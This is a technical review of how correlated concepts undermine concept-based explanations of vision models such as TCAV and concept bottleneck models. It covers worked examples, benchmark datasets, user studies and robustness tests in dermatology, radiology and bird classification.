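# Spurious concept correlations in concept-based explanations of high-stakes vision models

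## How concept-based explanations work and where correlations enter

Concept-based explanations account for a machine learning model's output through properties that people can name and check, which researchers call concepts. A concept might be "streaks" or "pigment network" (a mesh of brown lines) in a photograph of a skin lesion, "bone spur" in a knee x-ray, or "pedestrian" or "red light" in a road scene. Earlier explanation methods mostly produced saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision but leave the viewer to guess what about those pixels mattered.

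Concept-based explanations appeal most where mistakes can do serious harm and an expert is available to check them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses melanoma detection as its example. A clinician can't check a probability of cancer on its own, but can look at the lesion to see whether it has the streaks named in the explanation.

Concept-based explanations depend on each concept's name matching what the model used, and correlations in the training data can break that match. If streaks nearly always appear with a pigment network in the training images, a model can score "streaks" by detecting the pigment network and make few errors, while its explanation can still list "streaks" as the reason for its output. This is a spurious concept correlation if it may not hold in new cases, such as images from another hospital or camera.

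### Reading concepts out of a finished network

Some methods search for concepts inside a trained model without changing it. The best known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether "striped" matters to a network's recognition of zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations (the numbers that one layer computes). Then she trains a probe, here a linear classifier, to separate the two sets of activations. The boundary between them is a flat surface in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to this surface that points to the striped side. The pictures need not come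 from the network's training data, and a small number is sometimes enough. For one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

A CAV shows that the activations hold information about stripes. Whether the zebra score depends on it is a separate matter, which TCAV settles with a slope. Write $a_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, $v_C$ for the CAV of concept $C$ at that layer, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

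$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(a_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_{l,k}(a_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(a_l(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

In words: push the activations a tiny step in the "striped" direction and see whether the zebra score goes up. The TCAV score then runs over all images $X_k$ of the class and gives the share with a positive slope:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[ S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \big] ,$$

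where the term under the sum is 1 for an image with a positive slope and 0 for any other. If the slope is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The steepness of the slopes does not count, only their sign.

Training on any two sets of images yields a CAV, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. They also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the findings doctors rely on scored high. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a worse grade also scored fairly high, which was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

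Correlations enter through the example pictures. The probe will use whatever separates the concept's pictures from the random ones, including anything that happens to accompany the concept. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs filed under "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three nearest were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that CEOs wear. They present this kind of sorting as a way to find biases in the example pictures, and it is a good one. Repeated training doesn't reveal these biases because it replaces only the random pictures. Anything that accompanies the concept in all of its own pictures will therefore produce a stable, significant score.

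There is a second way in, which takes a line of algebra. Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions, as Kim and colleagues note for brown and black hair. Suppose the CAV for streaks lies at an angle $\theta$ of less than 90 degrees to the CAV for pigment network, so that

$$v_{\text{streaks}} = \cos\theta \, v_{\text{network}} + \sin\theta \, u ,$$

where $u$ is the part of "streaks" that has nothing to do with the network. If the melanoma score ignores $u$ entirely, its slope along "streaks" is just $\cos\theta$ times its slope along "network". The two slopes then have the same sign on every image. Because TCAV counts only signs, both concepts receive exactly the same score, though the model uses one of them. Kim and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the relative CAV, which comes from a probe trained to tell one concept's pictures from another's instead of from random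 ones.

### Building concepts into the model

The other family trains the model on concepts from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its standard form. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a concept detector $g$, which turns an image $x$ into concept scores $\hat c = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$, which turns those scores into a decision $\hat y = f(g(x))$. The image can affect the decision only through the scores. Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space to predict the grade of osteoarthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour to predict the species.

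Training needs images with both a label $y$ and concept labels $c$, and developers can fit the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits $g$ to predict the true concepts from images and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ actually produces, so $f$ can adapt to the detector's mistakes. Joint training fits everything at once and minimises

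$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big] ,$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors in the label, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ grows very large the result approaches sequential training. As it shrinks to zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concepts" are concepts in name only.

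On the bird photographs, the independent model chose the wrong species 24.0% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%. Joint training does better partly because it can adjust the concept scores to help predict the label. This also makes leakage more likely, where a concept's score carries information about other concepts or the label beyond what the true concept holds. Many later designs give each concept a vector of numbers instead of a single score, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows that most still fit the pattern of a detector followed by a label predictor.

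The main attraction of a CBM is that users can intervene on its concept scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has scored a bone spur where the knee image has only an artefact can replace the score $\hat c_j$ with the true value $c_j$. The label predictor $f$ then runs again on the corrected scores. Koh and colleagues tested this using the dataset's concept labels in place of a radiologist's corrections. Correcting two concepts per knee cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The procedure is more complicated for birds, because in most of the bird models $f$ takes raw scores that have no fixed "true" value. Koh and colleagues set each corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent, and they corrected related attributes, such as all the wing colours,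 together.

An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen to a patient's knee if someone removed the bone spur, as Koh and colleagues state explicitly.

Researchers have since combined the two families. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), they now also build bottlenecks out of CAVs, which avoids labelling a whole dataset, and use language models to write the list of concepts. Other methods drop concept labels altogether and discover concepts during training. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) write that labelling takes a great deal of human work, but that without labels nobody controls what the concepts mean.

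### Three kinds of correlation

Most discussions speak of "spurious correlation" as if it were one thing. For concept-based explanations it helps to ask what is correlated with what.

Two labelled concepts can be correlated. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) computed the correlation for every pair of concepts in the bird dataset and in a collection of German traffic signs. A blue forehead tends to appear with a blue crown, a yellow belly with yellow underparts, and an octagonal shape with the word "stop". Sinha and Zhang point out that CBMs assume concepts are independent of one another, which is plainly false for many lists of concepts.

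A concept can also be correlated with the label. Koh and colleagues imagine a dataset in which swelling is highly correlated with the grade of arthritis but does not cause it. A CBM will use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score will improve the prediction as long as the correlation holds. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) attributes such correlations to confounding, in which a third variable influences both the concept and the label. It also warns against treating predictive power as proof, because even the score along a random direction in a network's activations carries some information about the class.

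The hardest correlations to find are between a concept and a feature nobody labelled. Dermatologists may place a ruler beside lesions that look worrying, and a detector for "streaks" may then learn to respond to rulers. No concept score will show this, because "ruler" is not on the list of concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) gives an everyday example, in which a detector for "red fruit" responds to the fruit bowl. Explaining a decision by the presence of red fruit is then a mistake.

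Koh and colleagues tested how models handle a change of background. They cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training, then reshuffled the scenery for the test images. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the independent CBM misclassified 48.2%. The bottleneck helped because many species share a concept like "black wing", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. But the CBM's error was still twice its 24.0% on ordinary photographs, and the error of its concept scores also doubled, from 3.4% to 7.2%, though the pasting itself may account for some of the increase.

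### A worked example

Take 1,000 invented images of skin lesions. In 475 of them both pigment network and streaks are present, in 475 both are absent, in 25 there is only a network and in 25 there are only streaks. Each concept is present in 500 images, and their correlation is

$$\frac{475 \times 475 - 25 \times 25}{500 \times 500} = 0.9 .$$

Suppose the streaks detector actually detects pigment network, perfectly, and does not respond to streaks at all. It agrees with the streaks labels on 950 of the 1,000 images, so its accuracy is 95%. A detector that recognised real streaks but erred on 6% of images would score lower. If a new clinic sends images in which the two concepts are independent, with 250 images per thousand for each combination of present and absent, the proxy's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level. On images where only one of the two concepts is present, its accuracy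 is 0%. When each concept is present in half the images and their correlation is $r$, the accuracy of such a proxy is $(1+r)/2$, so a strong correlation is enough to produce a high test score.

Suppose a lesion needs a biopsy if it shows either concept, and a deliberately crude label predictor recommends one whenever the streaks score is high.

| The lesion shows | Images | Streaks score | Biopsy needed | Decision |
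|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and streaks | 475 | high | yes | biopsy: correct |
| Neither | 475 | low | no | no biopsy: correct |
| Network only | 25 | high | yes | biopsy: correct but unjustified |
| Streaks only | 25 | low | yes | no biopsy: wrong |

A wrong decision has an incorrect output. An unjustified decision has a correct output, but the model reached it through a concept that the image does not support. For example, the patient does need a biopsy, but the streaks given as the reason are not on the skin. Label accuracy is 97.5% and counts only the 25 wrong decisions as errors. Concept accuracy also counts the unjustified ones, if someone has labelled the concepts. Neither measure detects a problem in the 475 images where both concepts are present, because the explanation happens to describe the lesion correctly even though it misdescribes how the model reached its decision.

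If a dermatologist intervenes by correcting every streaks score, label accuracy stays at 97.5%. The 25 wrong decisions become right, while the 25 that were correct but unjustified become wrong, because the incorrect streaks score was the label predictor's only basis for recommending a biopsy.

A version of the same check can be run on real data. For each pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues compared a detector's accuracy on test images where the two agree (both present or both absent) with its accuracy where they differ. A detector that responds to its own concept should do equally well on both. On the bird images, accuracy where the concepts differ fell as the correlation rose, and the gap was widest for pairs with correlations near 1 or near −1. Such strongly correlated pairs most need the check, but they also have the fewest images of some kinds. Of 903 pairs of traffic-sign concepts,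 only 18 had enough images of every kind to compute it. The octagon and the word "stop" belong to a single sign, so photographs of real signs can hardly separate them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that has learned a spurious correlation. Six years later, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work still judges CBMs by concept and label accuracy alone.

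Some correlations between concepts are medically sound. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and also fill the lungs with fluid, so a radiologist who sees one finding is right to look harder for the other. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a severe lung condition, found that correcting correlated clinical concepts together repaired more wrong diagnoses than correcting them one at a time. These correlations come from the patient's illness, so they have a fair chance of holding at another hospital, unlike a correlation that comes from a ruler in the image. Even so, a sound correlation may improve the prediction but make the explanation worse. Raman and colleagues argue that a concept score should reflect only whether the concept is present, even when the model could infer it accurately from something else. A reader who takes "fluid in the lungs"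 to mean that the model detected fluid in the image will be misled if the model inferred it from the size of the heart.

### What the field tests on

How often these problems occur depends on the data, and the field relies on few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets those papers used most. Concept labels can be noisy, meaning they contain annotators' errors or uncertainty, or missing, meaning nobody recorded the concept's value.

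| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Noisy labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | yes | yes |
| CelebA | facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | yes | no |
| SkinCon | type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | yes | no |
| Derm7pt | melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | no | no |
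| CheXpert | chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | yes | yes |
| OAI | knee osteoarthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | not checkable | yes |
| PH2 | melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | no | no |
| CEBaB | restaurant ratings (text) | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| DTD | material texture | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | no | no |

Five of the ten datasets are medical, none shows a road, and well over half the papers used the bird dataset. Six of the datasets have noisy labels and five have missing labels. Only Derm7pt, PH2 and DTD have neither problem, and Skirzyński and colleagues mark the concepts of all three as subjective. They observe that when a model fails on such data, it is hard to know whether the model or the labels caused the failure, so they generate artificial images from a known rule.

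Attempts to repair the labels can also create correlations. Each annotation in the bird dataset came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow receives that label. They then dropped the rarer attributes, which left 112. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also makes every concept label a fixed function of the species. A detector can therefore predict "black wing" perfectly by recognising a crow, and a bird is labelled with a beak shape even when its beak is out of sight.

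The knee x-rays have a similar problem with missing labels. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed individual findings only for participants who had reached at least grade 2, the usual threshold for osteoarthritis, in either knee at any visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero for everyone else. This labels eight of the ten concepts "absent" for those participants, even if a small spur is visible, so a detector that responds only to a generally healthy-looking knee matches all eight labels.

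## The case that named concepts let people check an image model

Supporters of concept-based explanations value them because people can check them. *ReCAP* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing which concepts to consult, starts from the premise that a correct diagnosis is not enough in medicine, because clinicians and regulators also need to trust the reasoning. A heat map is hard to check. If it highlights the inner edge of a knee, the model could be responding to a bone spur or to a scratch on the film, and a radiologist who suspects the scratch has no specific claim to correct. If the model instead reports "bone spur: present", she can look for the spur and reject the claim if there isn't one. In a CBM, she can also correct the concept's score.

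A second argument is that the bottleneck makes the concept scores the whole basis of a CBM's decision. In an ordinary network, a probe may find "narrow joint space" in the activations, but it is hard to change that one concept and see whether the decision depends on it. Koh and colleagues therefore call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught".

### Accuracy and correction on knees and birds

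Models that made decisions about faces and animals through named attributes existed by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them, and researchers came to see a trade-off between accuracy and readable concepts. Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments are the founding result because they showed little or no such trade-off on one of the two tasks tested. On the knee x-rays, the root mean square error in the grade was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential model did as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. On the bird task, even the joint model was less accurate than an ordinary network.

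Koh and colleagues sketch a theory of when concepts should help. Suppose the image has $d$ dimensions, the model uses $k$ concepts, and both concepts and label are linear functions of the image plus noise, with variances $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$. As the training set grows, the error that an independent bottleneck makes beyond the unavoidable noise, divided by the same quantity for a direct model, is at most

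$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2} .$$

With 10 concepts, 100 dimensions and a label nine times as noisy as the concepts, the bound is 0.19. A model can therefore learn far more efficiently from a few clean concepts than from a noisy label. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a guide to intuition.

In the same experiments, building concepts into the network gave more accurate concept predictions than looking for them afterwards. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9.3% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential bottlenecks. On the knee data, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck.

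The later paper *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) also trained the concept detector to predict bird species directly, and added a penalty meant to keep different concepts' representations apart. The final decision still used only the concept scores. The model classified 84.1% of the birds correctly, against 82.3% for an ordinary network. Accuracy was still 84.0% when the concept scores were rounded to yes or no at test time, so the gain did not depend on extra information in the decimals.

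The main claim is that people can correct the model, and accuracy is only a precondition for that. Koh and colleagues reported large gains from intervention, but the corrections came from dataset labels, not from people. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten knee concepts were replaced, because its label predictor had been trained on true concept values. One joint model that put too little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when corrected. Koh and colleagues thought that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but wrote that showing this would take careful human studies.

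### When people do the correcting

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with a CBM as a second opinion. The model was right on 70% of the images. The seven participants who changed at least one concept score had an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the five who changed none, a difference far too small for a study this size to detect. The changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate but did not generally improve the model's diagnoses.

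When the doctors intervened, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they did not. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that intervening helps people trust the model about as much as they should. The difference may also arise because doctors intervene when they already disagree with the model.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 lay people play blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Players who saw the model's concepts, such as the value of their hand, chose the right move more often than players who saw only the suggestion. Letting players change the concepts gave no significant further gain, and there were signs that it led some to trust the model too much.

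The largest test so far is more favourable. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 705 people recruited online. About half classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the rest classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
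|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The overall differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. The best evidence that concepts help people contest a decision is that, when the model got emails wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

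Around a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the sparrow judges, those who made changes reached 86% accuracy, significantly more than the 79% of the label-only group, though they may also have been more motivated. The whole group, including those who made no changes, corrected 33% of the wrong concept scores and altered 5% of the correct ones. They left the other two thirds of the wrong scores unchanged, even though Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs in which every concept was plainly visible. In the email task, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, changing them did not improve accuracy.

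### Less room for shortcuts

Some also argue that bottlenecks make models more robust. A label predictor that receives only "black wing" and "long beak" can't respond directly to the forest behind the bird. Koh and colleagues provided the first evidence for this with a test in which they reshuffled the birds' backgrounds. They called it a toy experiment and did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

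Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou ran a similar test in 2023, with coloured backgrounds that matched the species in 80% of training images but only 30% of the shifted test images. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 27.7% for the ordinary network and from 83.6% to 32.9% for a standard joint CBM. The joint CBM's advantage on the shifted images was about 5 percentage points, compared with more than 14 in the test by Koh and colleagues. On a set of faces in which hair colour was the shortcut, the joint CBM again did better than the ordinary network, but the independent CBM did not.

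Medical images are a harder test because hospitals differ in their patients and equipment. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chest x-ray bottleneck without hand labelling. They asked GPT-4, a language model, for the visual signs of each disease. They used BioViL, a model trained on pairs of x-rays and radiology text, to compare each sign with every region of the image, and took the average similarity as the concept score. A linear layer turned the scores into a diagnosis.

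In one test, the training images showed a partly collapsed lung only in men and fluid around the lung only in women, and the test images reversed this. A network trained end to end was right on 21.7% of the test images, a linear classifier on BioViL's image features on 71.6%, and the bottleneck on 79.6%, so most of the improvement over the end-to-end network came from BioViL's features, not the concepts. The bottleneck had a larger effect when healthy training patients were all young and ill ones all old. The end-to-end network was then right on 3.3% of the test images, the linear classifier on 9.4%, and the bottleneck on 50.7%. That is about what guessing would achieve on two classes, so the bottleneck stopped the model from sorting patients by age but did not enable it to recognise illness in the reversed groups.

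Yan and colleagues also had a radiologist review the explanations for ten x-rays that the model had classified correctly, and the radiologist mostly agreed with the explanations. When the model was wrong, it was usually because a concept score was wrong. It classified one normal x-ray as pneumonia because of a high score for "presence of alveolar consolidation" (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), an error that an expert could see and correct. Supporters have this kind of check in mind, though ten correctly classified x-rays give little evidence of how often it works.

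### Taking the concepts from medical texts

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, extended this approach to 20 datasets of chest x-rays and skin lesions. They noted that the design of an image network favours some patterns before any training. With features from an untrained network instead of raw pixels, a simple classifier did 14.7 percentage points better on everyday photographs but 2.6 points worse on x-rays. They concluded that medical models need guidance from another source, and used the literature that doctors learn from.

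Their model, Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks (KnoBo), gets its concepts from 5.5 million articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A search program finds passages about each disease, and GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there lung opacity?" The questions must be answerable from the image and must not name the disease. The program then searches with each new question to generate more, until the list is long enough. Every concept comes with its supporting passage, so a doctor can check the source.

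The concept detectors learn from a separate collection of x-rays with doctors' reports. For each concept, a second language model labels 2,000 reports by whether each one mentions it, and a simple classifier learns to predict that label from the x-ray. Yang and colleagues kept the 150 concepts with the most accurate classifiers. No comparable reports exist for skin lesions, so they used captions written by a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

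The last step constrains the label predictor. A language model states for each pair of label and concept whether they should go together (+1) or not (−1). Training then minimises the usual classification error plus

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N N_C} \big\lVert \tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}} \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $W$ holds the weights that link the $N_C$ concepts to the $N$ labels, $W_{\text{prior}}$ holds the expected signs, and the hyperbolic tangent squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1. If lung opacity ought to count towards pneumonia, a negative weight costs the model something even where it would fit the training data better.

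Ten of the datasets pair each diagnosis with an irrelevant factor in training and reverse the pairing in the final test. The table compares KnoBo with a large image network trained end to end.

| Factor paired with the diagnosis | Ordinary network, same pairing | Ordinary network, reversed | KnoBo, same pairing | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
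| X-ray: age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: standing or lying down | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: source dataset | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 92.0% | 69.0% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 95.0% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: body site | 94.8% | 38.3% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin colour | 96.9% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
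| Skin: hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

On the reversed tests, KnoBo beat the end-to-end network by an average of 41.8 points on x-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. It scored 7 to 10 points lower than the network when the pairing stayed the same, as expected of a model that no longer relies on it. On the ten datasets without a planted pairing, KnoBo averaged 73.1% on x-rays, compared with the network's 70.2%, but 78.1% on skin lesions, compared with 84.3%. Yang and colleagues blame the machine-written captions for the shortfall on skin.

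KnoBo's average on the reversed x-ray tests dropped from 58.8% to 48.1% without the expected signs. A network trained on the same concept data but without a bottleneck reached 55.1%, so much of the gain on x-rays came from the medical knowledge in the training data. A model could have that knowledge without being any easier to inspect. The bottleneck itself mattered more on skin lesions, where KnoBo scored 70.5% and the network without a bottleneck scored 59.1%.

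Greater robustness does not guarantee that corrections will work on unfamiliar images. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), interventions on medical images from new sources have not improved performance consistently across datasets.

### Asking which concept would have fixed a mistake

Named concepts can also help diagnose an ordinary network that has no bottleneck. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) take a misclassified image and search for the change in concepts that would have led the network to the right answer. If a network fails to recognise a dog on a lawn and adding the concept "snow" would correct the error, the network has probably learned to expect dogs in snow.

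The method needs a bank of CAVs. For everyday images Abid and colleagues trained probes for 170 concepts, using 100 pictures with each concept and 100 without, and kept the 168 that were at least 70% accurate. Write $a(x)$ for the activations of the misclassified image, $h$ for the rest of the network, $y$ for the correct label and $\tilde v_i$ for the CAV of concept $i$, scaled to the largest amount of that concept seen in the training examples. The search finds weights $w_i$ that minimise

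$$L\Big(h\big(a(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde v_i\big),\, y\Big) + \alpha \sum_i |w_i| + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2 .$$

The first term is small when the altered activations produce the correct label. The other two terms favour small changes to few concepts. Limits on each $w_i$ rule out impossible changes. For example, the search cannot add water to a picture that already has water in it, or add more redness than any example showed. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help produce the correct label, and a large negative weight means that removing it would.

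To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal, planting one correlation in each network's training data. For one network, every training photograph of a dog contained snow, and it recognised 76% of dogs in snow but 12% of dogs elsewhere. They then applied the method to 50 mistakes from each network. On average, the planted concept was among the method's three top-ranked concepts for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for a control network without planted correlations. Ranking concepts by the slope that TCAV uses put the planted concept in the top three for only 0.3% of the mistakes, although TCAV was designed for whole classes rather than single images.

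Some cases were weaker than the average. For dogs on grass the figure was 70%. For birds on water it was 96%, but the method also named water in 66% of cases for the control network, so that result is weaker evidence that it detected the planted correlation. The method still worked in most scenarios when only about a fifth of the training images contained the planted concept. When the bank didn't include "snow", the method's top suggestions for the snow network were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. Abid and colleagues regard such answers as hints. "Mountain" does hint at snow, but "minibike" might not help a user who didn't already suspect it.

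They also applied the method to a network that sorts photographs into 114 skin conditions. For one kind of allergic rash, the training data included 259 images of the lightest skin and 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test images of this rash on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. Heat maps did not reveal this in the two examples shown for comparison. A heat map can mark where the skin is but can't easily show that its colour was the problem.

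The search starts from a known mistake, so it can explain wrong decisions. However, it gives nobody a reason to examine a confident decision that is correct but unjustified.

### What the case assumes

All of these results can support trust only if each concept score measures the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues say that their own interventions are valid only to the extent that predicted concepts match true ones. They estimate this match by concept accuracy on held-out images, but a model that detects a proxy for the concept can also score well on that measure. The bird detectors that Heidemann and colleagues tested suggest that this problem occurs in practice.

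KnoBo's expected signs rest on the same assumption. Lung opacity should count towards pneumonia, but KnoBo applies that rule to a score. If the score responds to something other than opacity, the rule counts that as evidence of pneumonia, and the weight still looks medically justified. This is a real concern because KnoBo's accuracy was below 50% on the reversed x-ray tests for age and for position, so it was still using the planted pairing to some extent. Its label predictor receives only concept scores, so those scores must carry information about age and position. Some of that information may be legitimate, since older people do have more of certain findings, but some may be leakage, and label accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

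A reader also can't always verify a concept by looking at the image. Two medical students rated a sample of KnoBo's concepts from 1 to 4. The x-ray concepts taken from PubMed averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but 2.77 for how well a person could verify them from the image.

Counterfactual explanations depend on what their CAVs have captured. The probe for dark skin was trained on photographs of the darkest and lightest skin types in the same collection, so any other difference between the two groups, such as the diseases they show, could be part of the "dark skin" direction. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a method for auditing concept explanations, treats even readable ones as claims to test and points out that they can change with the choice of example pictures or network layer even when the model stays the same.

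## The case that a concept score need not track its concept

Sceptics mostly accept the accuracy figures that supporters report, but dispute that they prove a detector responds to its concept. When the test images share the correlations of the training images, a detector can score well by responding to features that merely occur alongside the concept.

The bird dataset provides an unusually direct argument for this view. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-wide majority-vote labels with what annotators recorded for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. A photograph can differ from its species' label because body parts are hidden or because males and females look different. The detectors of Koh and colleagues nevertheless matched the majority-vote labels 96.6% of the time.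 Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy this high must come from recognising the species and filling in its typical features. That is slightly too strong, since a good detector could also be right where a careless annotator was wrong. But agreement rose only to about 84% when they kept just the annotations workers marked as definite, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

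They also trained classifiers only on the annotators' records for each photograph. The best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. Noise in the records lowers the first figure, so it is only a rough guide to what the concepts can support. Even so, the gap leaves a lot of accuracy that the named concepts would still have to explain.

### Erasing the concept from the image

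If a detector responds to a bird's bill, its bill scores should fall when the bill disappears. Heidemann and colleagues tested this by editing the bill out of a photograph. The model still assigned high confidence to the concepts of a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape. For two of these three concepts, confidence stayed high even after they removed the whole head. This is one photograph, and a headless bird is unlike any training image, so the test shows what can happen but not how often.

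The other check covers the whole test set and compares images where two concepts agree with images where they differ. At high positive correlations, accuracy drops on images where the concepts differ, a result based on 119 pairs of bird concepts with a correlation above 0.6. At strongly negative correlations, accuracy is lower on images where the concepts agree, because those images are then rare, but this result is based on a single pair.

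The two tests can also disagree. On German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. Accuracy for "2" was lower on images with only one of the digits, while accuracy for "1" hardly changed, which suggests that the problem was in the detector for "2". But erasing the 1 barely changed either score, and erasing the 2 changed both, which suggests that both detectors responded to the 2. In some of the five models that Heidemann and colleagues trained, neither digit seemed to matter. They suspect that other concepts or features were involved, which comparing two concepts at a time can't reveal.

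### Shapes with a known correlation

Heidemann and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 images, each showing two to four objects. The concepts were six shapes, while size, colour and material varied at random. Generating the images let them set the correlation between two shapes in the training images and test the detectors on images without that correlation.

The first pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. The icosphere seems to be harder to learn even without a correlation, so the network apparently learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. The amount of data matters because a network can learn to tell the shapes apart only from images that contain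 just one of them. If each shape appears in half the images, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 500 such images in 10,000, and only 100 when a fifth of the data is used for training.

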